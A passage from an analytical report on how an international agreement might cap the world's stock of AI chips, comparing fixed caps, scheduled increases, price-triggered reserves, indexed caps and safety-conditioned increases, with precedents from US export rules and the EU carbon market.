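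One participant expects a tight limit on chip supply to gain 15 to 30 years and calls this approach "Plan A*". One reply counts it among roughly five plans that can compete with the scenario's own. The participant doesn't give a number of chips or say that the number would never rise, so Plan A* supports a low cap more clearly than a fixed one.

By a rough calculation, the estimate of a 15- to 30-year delay requires algorithmic progress to slow sharply. Suppose that the chip stock and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold a year, raising effective computation ninefold. The AI Futures Project puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, and four more years at the present pace would multiply effective computation by about 6,600. If the chip stock stopped growing today, algorithms would have to supply all of that increase. For this to take 19 years instead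 of four, a delay of 15 years, algorithmic progress would have to fall from threefold to 1.6-fold a year. For a delay of 30 years, it would have to fall to 1.3-fold.

A slowdown of that size is conceivable, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, freezing the stock of chips would extend the four years to only eight. The estimate therefore depends on how much a chip shortage slows research, which nobody has measured.

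### A draft treaty that fixes something else

A draft treaty for a "global compute cap" would limit the computation used to develop an AI system rather than the number of chips, so it does not support a fixed stock cap. It would ban systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. A country could own any number of chips and still comply, as long as it used them to run permitted models.

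Its thresholds aren't permanent either. The parties would review them at least once a year, and the text states that dangerous systems will take less computation as algorithms improve. An international agency could also adjust the thresholds, or lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build advanced AI safely.

Even people who wanted a single clear limit included yearly bargaining, because they expected the right number to change. A fixed cap on the stock of chips has the same problem. Better algorithms make a given stock more dangerous over time, which is a reason to lower the cap, while growing demand makes it less adequate for ordinary use, which is a reason to raise it.

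A fixed cap may only postpone the bargaining it is supposed to avoid. If demand kept doubling and chip rents tripled, governments would have to renegotiate during a shortage, with chip owners lobbying to keep the cap and their customers lobbying to raise it.

### The case for increases agreed in advance

With a schedule, investors know how many chips they will be able to install and when. AI companies reserve capacity a year or more ahead, and a new chip factory takes longer than that to build. Once a fixed cap of 40 million chips is reached, the chip industry can sell only 8 million replacements a year, less than a quarter of the 34 million chips it would deliver in 2026 on the present trend. If the cap doubles every year, the industry can sell enough chips to add 20 million to the stock in the first year, 40 million in the second and 80 million in the third. Chip makers could accept such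 a schedule and might even support it.

Scheduled increases would also give member governments a reason to stay in the agreement. Under a fixed cap, a country that wants more computing capacity can get it only by renegotiating, buying someone else's allowance or breaking the agreement. Under a schedule, it can wait for the next increase, and the other members can threaten to withhold that increase if it cheats.

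Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the fullest argument against moving too slowly. Its author helped write parts of *AI 2040* but speaks only for himself. He thinks the biggest danger is that the deal collapses before anyone has used the extra time it provided. He cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades until Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

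These precedents show that arms agreements end, but not that a rising limit would have kept them in force. Russia suspended New START over tensions about Ukraine, and a right to a few more warheads each year would hardly have changed its decision. The argument for a rising limit is stronger for chips, because companies and consumers want more of them every year, whereas demand for warheads comes only from defense ministries.

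His other reasons concern secret projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a hidden project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms would let smaller projects do work that once required a giant data center. Astral Codex Ten concludes that governments should finish what they want to do within a decade or two.

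These are good arguments for a deadline on safety research, but they support a growing chip stock only if the added chips help to meet that deadline, for instance by running AI systems that work on safety. In the first years of an agreement, a fixed stock running better models might do that work just as well.

Plan S, the scenario's near-total halt to AI development, raises the same issue. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi explains that the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for. An agreement has to allow continued progress and give people some benefit. Yet the version of Plan S that Daniel Kokotajlo describes would let companies build data centers to serve existing models. Its supporters could therefore accept a rising chip cap if other rules prevented the new chips from being used to develop better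 models.

### How a schedule could rise

Negotiators also have to choose between increases of a fixed amount and increases of a fixed percentage. Suppose they add 28 million chips a year to the initial 20 million. After three years the cap reaches 104 million, which is what the example needs if inference demand doubles annually. After five years the cap is 160 million, well short of the 392 million needed. Fixed increases eventually fall behind steady percentage growth, though they do less harm if demand grows slowly.

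If the cap doubles on a single day each year, companies have reason to hoard chips in the weeks beforehand and install them all at once. Increases of 19% a quarter reach the same level after a year with smaller rushes to install chips, but they give users less room early in the year. They also create more dates on which a government can threaten to block the next increase.

### The permit system in *AI 2040*

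The best-known schedule for chips comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In its scenario, the US and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips and send them only to data centers that both can audit. Later, when AI systems and robots are expanding the economy so fast that governments fear the consequences, the participating countries agree to limit their production of chips and robots to "only" fourfold growth a year. The US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

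Companies need permits for this capacity and can trade them. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau explains that governments auction the permits and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The scenario's cap therefore binds even though it rises fourfold a year.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that nations restrict growth to "about one doubling a year" through cap-and-trade on compute and robots. He is talking about the whole economy, which in the scenario grows by around 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. The fourfold limit applies to the production of chips and robots. Both limits can hold because much of the economy grows more slowly than the number of chips.

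A negotiator who mistook "one doubling" for the chip limit would get a much lower cap. After three years, a quantity that doubles annually is 8 times its starting size, while one that grows fourfold annually is 64 times. The fourfold limit applies to production and a stock cap applies to chips in place, but this makes little difference. If deliveries grow fourfold a year from 13.5 million in 2025, the example's stock reaches about 1,150 million after three years, before retirements, compared with 1,280 million under a stock cap that rises fourfold a year.

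The figure of 5 billion chips is less extreme than it seems. If it refers to a stock, it is about 350 times what the US had in March 2026. Reaching that level in 2032 would take growth of 2.4- to 2.8-fold a year, close to the world's recent pace of 2.5- to 3-fold. Fourfold growth also can't last through the whole scenario, because *AI 2040* has the chip stock growing about 100-fold between 2033 and 2040, an average of only 1.9-fold a year.

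Plan A's permit system is a weaker precedent for a safety cap than it looks. Kokotajlo says the system isn't one of the plan's core principles, and that the countries adopt it because they worry that rapid growth could be destabilizing. The plan relies mainly on audited data centers and a separate limit on AI capabilities to protect against dangerous AI. A government that doubts either safeguard shouldn't assume that fourfold growth in chips is safe just because the scenario allows it.

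The dividend could also make the schedule hard to stop. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario ties the dividend to computing capacity, and it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. If voters' incomes depended on the next increase in chips, few politicians would want to delay it over a safety concern. It would be safer for governments to pay out a steady sum from the auction revenue and save the rest.

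Governments could combine tradable permits with a fixed cap as easily as with scheduled increases, because trading changes who holds the permitted chips but not how many there are. With a fixed cap, permits would become steadily more expensive as demand grew, so selling them every year would raise more money than selling them once at the start.

Permits could also cover computation instead of chips, as in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026). The paper estimates that OpenAI performs around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer users, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day. Converting such a figure into a number of chips is error-prone. The paper assumes that an H100 performs 133.8 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is its speed without the circuits designed for AI. With those circuits, it performs about 10¹⁵ a second. Completing 10²⁷ operations in a year would take about 237,000 H100s running constantly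 at the lower speed, or 32,000 at the higher speed. Permits for operations would avoid this conversion, but inspectors would have to measure how many operations every chip performed.

### The American chip caps of 2025

Governments have tried numerical chip caps on a large scale only once, and never jointly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, an export regulation that limited how many American AI chips most countries could import. Eighteen close allies faced no national limit, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Each of the roughly 120 other countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

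The rule measured total processing performance, so its chip counts were roughly H100-equivalents. A country that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Companies that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 chips over two years, or an average of 40,000 a quarter. The rule combined a fixed national cap with an allowance that grew over time for approved companies.

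The administration argued that the limits would keep the most powerful AI training in the US and allied countries, make smuggling to China harder, and still leave enough chips for ordinary use. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count toward the national limit.

A flat limit for every country can't reflect how many chips each needs for inference. India and Portugal got the same limit of 50,000 chips, although India has well over a hundred times as many people. In the earlier chatbot example, 50,000 H100s could serve about 210 million users, which is plenty for Portugal but far too few for India, even before counting demand from agents.

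The same limit did little to prevent large training runs. At 40% of full speed, 50,000 H100s could complete about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, about a third of the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025. The limit was arguably too high to prevent advanced training in a small country, even though it was too low for inference in a large one.

Most criticism of the rule concerned trade and diplomacy. Nvidia said it would harm innovation and American competitiveness. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries in the rule's second tier, and that a formal notice of rescission would follow.

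Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so its failure is little evidence about whether inspectors could verify a cap. It does show that a limit is weak when one government chooses it for others. The capped countries had no part in setting the limits, and the US, which held most of the world's chips, placed no limit on itself. A new administration could drop the rule without breaking a promise to anyone. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but a flat share for every country would invite the same complaints.

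### The designs after three years

The worked example starts with 20 million H100-equivalents. The fixed cap allows 40 million throughout. One schedule allows 40 million in the first year, 80 million in the second and 160 million in the third. A faster schedule, which uses Plan A's growth rate, allows 80 million, 320 million and 1,280 million. The table compares each third-year cap with the need at the end of that year. All figures are illustrative and in millions of H100-equivalents.

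| Cap in the third year | Need of 104 (*g* = 2) | Need of 332 (*g* = 3) | Need of 1,508 (*g* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 40 | 64 short | 292 short | 1,468 short |
| Doubling each year: 160 | 56 spare | 172 short | 1,348 short |
| Fourfold each year: 1,280 | 1,176 spare | 948 spare | 228 short |

The fixed cap of twice the present stock is too low in every column, though it would come close if demand grew only 1.5-fold a year, the bottom of the supported range. The need would then be 48.5 million, which is 8.5 million above the cap, and chip rents would rise by about 27% at an elasticity of 1. The doubling schedule would leave 111.5 million spare in that case. Choosing the fixed cap therefore means relying on slow growth in demand. If demand does grow slowly, the doubling schedule would be less safe than the fixed cap.

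Several of the largest numbers in the table couldn't occur, because factories couldn't make that many chips. The next table accounts for this limit: on the present trend, the world could have roughly 350 million H100-equivalents after three years. It includes only the shortage that the cap causes and only the spare chips that factories could have built.

| Cap in the third year | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 5 |
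|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 40 | 64 short | 292 short | 310 short |
| Doubling each year: 160 | 56 spare | 172 short | 190 short |
| Fourfold each year: 1,280 | 246 spare | 18 spare | no effect |

The fourfold schedule would leave users with as many chips as they would have without an agreement, because factories could only bring the stock to about 54 million after one year and 138 million after two, well below the caps of 80 and 320 million. Governments would still have to pay for inspections, and they could tell voters that they had capped AI. A cap that grows at the same rate does limit the number of chips in *AI 2040*, because robots there build factories and power plants faster than human workers can.

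A scheduled cap that rises more slowly than demand still binds, though later than a fixed cap. If demand triples each year, the need reaches the first-year limit of 40 million after about 11 months. The shortage ends when the cap doubles at the start of the second year, but it returns in month 20 and again in month 28, lasting longer each time. Over three years, the scheduled cap binds for about 14 months, compared with 25 months for the fixed cap. The shortages are also milder. At the end of the third year, users want 2.1 times the available inference capacity under the schedule and 10 times under the fixed cap.

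Small errors in forecasting demand growth take longer to appear. If demand grows 2.2-fold a year, the doubling schedule first binds in the sixth year. By then the governments that signed the agreement may have left office, and their successors would have to decide whether to renegotiate.

### Setting a schedule against supply

A cap limits anything only if it stays below what factories can deliver, so negotiators need a forecast of supply as well as of demand. AI 2027 forecast in 2025 that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast was reasonably accurate for the first year, implying about 22.5 million chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million sold through 2025. A cap that rose at the same rate would allow 228 million in the example's third year, well below the 350 million that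 factories could deliver on the present trend.

Supply may not stay on that trend. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build computing capacity and having it ready. OpenAI's computing stock, worth over $15 billion, had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Measured from 2025, the stock's value would then grow only about 1.5-fold a year on average. Because chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, capacity would roughly double each year.

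If growth in the world's stock of chips slowed in the same way, a cap that doubled every year would bind at first and later have almost no effect. This failure would draw little attention, because nobody would be reaching the limit and complaining about it. Negotiators could guard against this with a schedule whose growth rate falls over time, for instance from doubling each year to growing 1.5-fold each year after three years. If supply then grew faster than expected, the cap would bind harder than they had intended.

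### Who gets the new chips

Some of the increase under a rising cap could also go to AI development. The example holds training and research at 8 million chips under every cap, but some rules would let them grow. One of Kokotajlo's ideas for American policy, as listed by 80,000 Hours, is to require companies to use 80% of their computing capacity to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development.

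Under the fixed cap of 40 million, a 20% limit on development allows 8 million chips, the same number as in the example. Under the doubling schedule, it allows 32 million in the third year, four times as many as under the fixed cap. Under the fourfold schedule, with 350 million chips built, it allows 70 million, nearly nine times as many as under the fixed cap. A percentage rule that holds development constant under a fixed cap would therefore let it expand under a schedule, even if every company obeyed. Governments that choose a schedule would need to limit development to an absolute number of chips, and inspectors would have to check that number separately from the total.

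## Caps that adjust to evidence

An adjustable cap changes by a stated rule when a price, an index or a safety finding changes. Governments that use one don't have to forecast demand years ahead, but they have to decide what the cap should respond to. Economists have long studied a simpler version of this choice, which is whether to limit the amount of something harmful or charge a fee for it.

### Weitzman's result

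A government could limit AI chips by capping their number or by charging a fee for each one. If it knew exactly what chips were worth and how dangerous they were, it could use either method. For example, if 100 million chips were the right number, it could cap the stock there or set the fee at which companies would choose to hold that many. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which method works better when the government must decide before it knows the costs. If demand turns out higher than expected, a cap keeps the number of chips fixed and their price rises, whereas under a fixed fee companies hold more chips.

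Let *v* be the amount by which the value of one more chip falls for every million chips added, and *h* the amount by which the harm from one more chip rises. Let σ² be the variance of the government's error about a chip's value. Restated for chips, Weitzman's result is

expected advantage of a fee over a cap = σ² × (*v* − *h*) ÷ 2*v*²

A cap does better than a fee when harm rises steeply with the number of chips (*h* is larger than *v*), and worse when restraint quickly becomes costly (*v* is larger than *h*).

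Suppose *v* is $50 and each chip turns out to be worth $1,000 a year more than expected. Under a fee, companies install 20 million more chips than a cap would have allowed, and gain $10 billion a year after paying the fee. If *h* is $10, those chips do $2 billion of harm beyond what the fee covers, so the fee is better than the cap by $8 billion. If *h* is $200, the extra harm is $40 billion, so the cap is better by $30 billion. These amounts are illustrative.

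Nobody has measured *h* for AI chips. If harm grows in proportion to use, as it might with ordinary fraud, *h* is close to zero and a fee is better. A threshold in harm would favor a cap. Weitzman's examples of thresholds include the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defense that just neutralizes an opponent's offense. For chips, the threshold might be the stock at which a country could train an uncontrollable system before others could respond.

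A threshold favors a cap only if governments know roughly where it is. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the ten doublings between 1 million and about 1 billion chips. Going from 50 to 100 million chips then has a one-in-ten chance of crossing it, and so does going from 100 to 200 million. The second step adds twice as many chips for the same risk, so the expected harm per added chip falls, and the formula then favors a fee.

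Other parts of Weitzman's analysis favor a cap over a fee. A cap does better when the value and the harm of chips tend to rise together. A better training method could easily raise both, and under a fee, companies would then buy more chips just when each chip had become more dangerous. A cap also does better when governments don't know how strongly buyers respond to prices. If the elasticity of demand is between 0.5 and 1.5, a fee that tripled the price of chips could cut their use by a factor of 1.7 to 5.2.

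A cap is therefore the safer starting point, mainly because a badly chosen fee can go much further wrong. But Weitzman compares a single cap with a single fee, each fixed for some time. He says the ideal instruction would state what to do in every possible situation, but would be too complicated to write. An adjustable cap is a crude version of that instruction, with one or two conditions.

Trading permits between countries also needs some care. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's model, finds that fixed limits can do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. The US government probably doesn't see a chip in Texas and a chip in China as substitutes at all, even if companies would trade them one for one.

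### A reserve that opens at a set price

Governments can combine a cap with a price by holding back some permits and releasing them when permits become expensive. Suppose the worked example's cap of 40 million H100-equivalents comes with a reserve of 16 million permits in two equal blocks. Without a cap, a chip rents for $2 an hour. The agreement releases a block whenever a permit costs more than $1 an hour, or about $8,800 a year, because a chip then rents for $3. If demand for inference doubles every year and its elasticity is 1, the reserve works like this:

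1. Demand reaches the cap in month 17, and permits start to have a price.
2. The rent reaches $3 in month 24, and the agreement releases 8 million permits. Once owners have installed the chips, the rent falls to $2.40.
3. The rent is back at $3 in month 28, which releases the other 8 million.
4. In month 31 the rent passes $3 again, and the reserve is empty.

The reserve therefore delays a 50% price increase by about seven months. Keeping the rent at $3 until the end of the third year would take 32 million permits. A reserve protects well against a modest forecasting error or a temporary surge, but it can't make up for a cap that grows much more slowly than demand.

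The reserve should open in response to the price of permits rather than chip rents, because rents can rise for reasons other than the cap, as they did in the 2026 shortage. Extra permits would not have produced any more chips that year. If a cap had been in place but not binding, permits would have cost almost nothing, and the reserve would correctly have stayed closed.

The European Union's price trigger for carbon permits would suit chips badly. According to the Swedish Energy Agency's *The market stability reserve*, the EU can release up to 100 million permits if the price stays above three times its two-year average for more than six months. A price that doubled every year would always be about 1.85 times its average over the previous two years, so it would never trigger a release. The price would have to grow about fourfold a year to do that. For a market that grows this fast, a trigger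 set in dollars makes more sense.

Companies would also try to influence whether the permit price reaches the trigger. Those that already own chips profit from scarcity and would want to keep the price just below the trigger, while those waiting to buy would want to push it above. Holding regular public auctions and averaging the price over several months would make it harder to manipulate.

### The H200 rule and other indexes

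A cap can also follow an index, which is some measured quantity that rises or falls over time. The United States already limits some chip exports to China in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, ended the presumption that the government would refuse export licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Officials now consider each application, subject to a volume limit:

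permitted exports of a chip to China and Macau = 50% of shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States

The formula measures both sides in processing performance and includes American shipments from the chip's commercial launch to the date of the application. The rule covers only chips below set limits for arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth, which are about 1.3 and 1.9 times the H100's figures.

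The think tank CNAS (2026) applies the formula to estimated sales. If Nvidia has sold 2 million H200s and 85% went to American customers, those customers bought 1.7 million and China may buy up to half that, or 850,000. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the limit between 787,000 and 1 million. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, 850,000 of them would nearly double the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

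The index has almost stopped rising. Recorded combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to IFP, as buyers switched to newer chips. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for American customers, they would have raised the Chinese limit by only 11,500. A cap indexed to an aging product soon becomes a fixed cap. The limit also can't fall, because past shipments always count toward it.

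Each chip model has its own allowance, so the total depends on how many models the government approves. CNAS calculates that exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if officials licensed every chip the rule newly allows.

A separate condition may matter more than the 50% volume limit. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. IFP finds little public evidence that selling existing H200 stocks would do this, but strong evidence that making new H200s would. It estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s. If officials apply this condition strictly, they could keep exports far below the volume limit.

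The rule limits cumulative exports of particular chips, so it is only a partial model for a stock cap. If an agreement let China hold half as much capacity as the United States, China's limit in the worked example would be 7.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 2 million it has now. But that limit would double whenever the American stock doubled, because a cap indexed to another country's holdings fixes only the ratio between the two and doesn't limit the world total.

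Governments could tie the cap to use instead. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes how carbon markets do this through benchmarking, where each company's permits equal its output multiplied by a standard amount of pollution per unit. If chip permits worked the same way, a provider that served twice as many tokens would get twice as many permits. Efficient providers would have permits to spare, but companies would also have a reason to run pointless requests to raise their token counts.

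Indexing the cap to algorithmic progress, so that training potential stayed constant, would cut it by about two thirds a year, while indexing it to inference demand might double it. Negotiators would still have to decide how much weight to give each index.

### Increases that depend on safety findings

A cap can be designed to rise only after inspectors or researchers have found that a larger stock would be safe enough, rather than in response to demand. One fairly simple test, based on the argument that the number of chips inspectors can't account for matters more than their share, would let the cap double only if the unexplained chip-hours under the new cap would be equivalent to fewer than 200,000 chips. Raising the cap from 40 million to 80 million chips would then require inspectors to account for more than 99.75% of chip-hours, and raising it to 160 million would require more than 99.875%.

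If they reach the first standard after one year but miss the second a year later, the cap stays at 80 million during the third year. Inference demand reaches 96 million chips by the end of that year, but only 72 million are available for it. At an elasticity of 1, rents would then be a third higher than without a cap, which seems tolerable for a delay of one year.

Such a test covers secret diversion but not the danger of the models themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions for their proposed ban on large training runs, though they leave the details open. The conditions include a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, expert consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring. These come closer to what governments care about, but two governments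 could disagree about whether the same research satisfies them.

### What went wrong with Europe's carbon cap

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) set a cap that turned out to be too high. Companies must hold one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and may save unused permits for later. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the number of unused permits rose from about 950 million at the end of 2011 to almost 2 billion a year later. The price had fallen below €4 a tonne, compared with a past average of €30. By 2013 the surplus exceeded 2.1 billion permits, according to the European Commission (2014), more than enough to cover the system's emissions for that year, 1,895 million tonnes.

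The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) attributes the surplus of permits mainly to the economic crisis and a large inflow of international credits, which companies could use in place of permits. Companies produced less and needed fewer permits, but governments kept supplying them on a fixed schedule. The Commission expected the surplus to pass 2.6 billion permits by 2020.

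The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million emissions permits, which barely affected the price. It then created a market stability reserve. I4CE's *The EU ETS and the Market Stability Reserve* (2015) explains that, under the original proposal, the reserve would take in 12% of the surplus each year while the surplus was above 833 million permits, do nothing between 833 and 400 million, and release 100 million a year below 400 million. With a surplus of 2.1 billion, it would remove 252 million permits in the first year. If nothing else changed, it would take about seven years to bring the surplus down to 833 million.

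The reserve began operating in 2019. The surplus that year was 29% below its 2013 peak, partly because the postponed permits went into the reserve, according to the European Commission's *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*. The review also found that the reserve had helped the market withstand the shock of Covid-19. Since 2023, the EU has permanently canceled more than 3 billion permits.

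European politicians have still kept changing the rule. The EU cancels permits in the reserve above a threshold of 400 million, and in 2026, with energy prices high, the Commission proposed stopping the cancellations indefinitely. Member states wanted to suspend them until the end of 2030 and then set the threshold at 800 million (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). Parliament preferred 650 million from February 2027. They settled on 700 million on 20 October (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78 (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*, gives a longer-term reason for the change, which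 is to keep a buffer against shortages after the mid-2030s.

A chip agreement would need to respond faster than this. The surplus approached 2 billion in 2012, but the reserve began seven years later, and a chip stock that doubled every year would grow 128-fold over such a delay. The reserve's 12% rate would also be too low. If a chip cap doubled each year but demand grew only 1.5-fold, 111.5 million permits would be unused at the end of the third year of the worked example, and a 12% rule would withdraw only 13 million of them.

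European officials could cancel permits by changing a registry, without closing a factory. Governments could cancel unused chip permits the same way, but once a company had installed the chips, they would have to make it switch them off. A reserve for surplus chip permits would therefore have to act before companies used them, perhaps by canceling any that stayed unused for a year. Some companies would install chips they didn't need just to keep their permits, so the rule would work best if owning idle chips cost much more than buying a new permit later.

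### Starting low and releasing later

One reason to set the first cap low is Davidson's point that chips are easier to add than to remove. Another is that a shortage quickly raises the permit price, whereas a surplus is harder to measure because the price can't fall below zero. A cap 1% above what users need and a cap ten times as high both produce a price near zero, and that price doesn't show whether anyone is using the spare chips for forbidden work.

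How much a low cap costs depends on how soon governments release more permits. Suppose users spend $167 billion a year on inference chips when the cap starts to bind, as in the earlier scarcity example, and demand then doubles every year with an elasticity of 1. If governments release enough permits after six months, and the chips are available immediately, the total value lost is about $2 billion. The loss is $19 billion if they wait one year and $224 billion if they wait two. Doubling the delay makes the loss roughly ten times as large, so a low first cap is an inexpensive precaution only if governments release more permits quickly.

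The potential loss from a cap that is too high has no comparable limit. In the example with tripled rents, a low cap costs $216 billion a year. A catastrophe that destroyed one year of world output would cost about $115 trillion, so the low cap would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. For human extinction, a much smaller reduction would be enough. But nobody knows how much a lower cap reduces the risk. If a dangerous training run needs only 1% of today's stock, setting the cap at 40 million chips instead of 104 million may reduce the risk very little.

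A simple comparison between lost output and catastrophe also leaves out permanent losses. A country can later make up some delayed economic growth, but it cannot reverse deaths that occur because a useful medical system arrives late.

Limited factory capacity is a serious practical problem for this approach. In early 2026, all three major makers of the memory used in AI chips had sold their entire output for the year, according to IFP, and two of them were building plants that would not reach mass production until at least 2027. Demand for the most advanced chip production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, was about three times its capacity. If a low cap left chipmakers selling little but replacements, they would have no reason to finish these expansions. If governments later released 40 million permits, the chips could take years to arrive.

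Existing factories can change what they make much faster than companies can build new ones. IFP reports that Nvidia stopped making H200s in early March 2026, moved the capacity to its newer chips, and announced later that month that it would restart. Governments could therefore pay to keep spare production lines open, or buy finished chips and store them under joint seal. Stored chips would be ready within months, but they would lose value as newer ones came out. A country that broke the agreement could also seize any chips stored on its territory.

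A painful cap could also cause the agreement to collapse. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% under a generous cap, 0.5% under a tight one, and 5% if the agreement collapses. The tight cap is then worse if it raises the yearly chance of collapse by more than about 11 percentage points. These probabilities are invented to show the trade-off, but several years of tripled rents could plausibly raise the chance of collapse by that much.

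The parties will also overstate their needs. Weitzman points out that producers have an incentive to mislead planners under either a cap or a fee, but can't hide the truth later if the planners can measure what they do. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, about twice the maximum that the American rule was likely to permit. PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the US government considered limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had said they wanted. Large companies were expected to apply through several customers. None of this proves that the orders were inflated, but under a quota every buyer has a reason to ask for more.

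This is an argument for responding to permit prices after the agreement starts, since companies have to spend money to move them. It also affects the starting point, because if governments base allowances on past holdings, companies will rush to install chips before the counting date. Choosing a date that has already passed would prevent this but make the count less accurate.

A moderately low first cap seems better than a generous one, as long as some permits are released automatically and chipmakers can count on selling enough to keep expanding. A very low cap without those two conditions would probably fail before governments had learned much from it.

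### Finke's conditions for relaxing limits

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) has the fullest discussion of when to relax such limits. It assumes an agreement, signed by the NATO countries and China, that limits the computation used to train a model. Finke looked at the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties sets criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. The exit terms mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

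Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave governments (sovereignty), and whether similar terms have worked before (precedent). The table gives his qualitative ratings.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
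| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Progress in preparedness scores best on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it yet. One candidate test would require that skilled testers fail to extract harmful output from a capable model. In an open challenge that Finke describes, several testers defeated a well-protected model on all ten test cases within five days. This kind of test is fairly easy to check but covers only misuse. Counting incidents seems even easier, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could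 cause incidents on purpose, and a period with few incidents under the limit is weak evidence about what would happen without it.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The governments would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no realistic chance that a non-member could catch up.

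The plan reflects how little anyone knows about safety conditions, but its timing suits a training limit much better than a stock cap, because a training limit lets companies keep buying chips to serve customers. If a stock cap of 40 million stayed fixed for five years while inference demand doubled annually, users would want twelve times the available capacity, and at an elasticity of 1 the rent would be twelve times as high. Governments could keep Finke's five-year process for deciding when to allow more AI development, but they would need to review the chip stock at least every year.

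The four-month notice period is also less effective under a stock cap, because a departing country already has its chips and could redirect them within days. Inspectors would therefore have to stay until the notice expired.

### Who decides, and what happens in a deadlock

For limits that must change quickly, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel meet regularly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update computation thresholds without full approval from Parliament. Their panel would use capability tests to see when developers can reach a known level of performance with less computation, then adjust the threshold.

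Experts can measure permit prices and unexplained chip-hours reasonably well. They are less suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, and Finke expects governments to resist a council that might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently than they would. It would make sense to have a technical agency take the measurements, use a formula for small adjustments to the cap, and require the governments' consent for large ones.

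If changing the cap requires the consent of two dominant powers, either can block a change, and the outcome then depends on what happens by default when they disagree. The table assumes that the United States and China deadlock after the first year of the worked example, with the cap at 40 million. It shows the position at the end of the third year if inference demand doubles annually and has an elasticity of 1.

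| Default | Cap in the third year (million) | Rent, compared with no cap | Who can win by refusing to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap stays the same | 40 | 3 times | The government that wants fewer chips |
| The cap rises 25% a year | 62.5 | 1.8 times | Mostly the government that wants fewer chips |
| The cap doubles every year | 160 | The same | The government that wants more chips |
| The agreement ends | None | The same, once factories catch up | The government that wants more chips |

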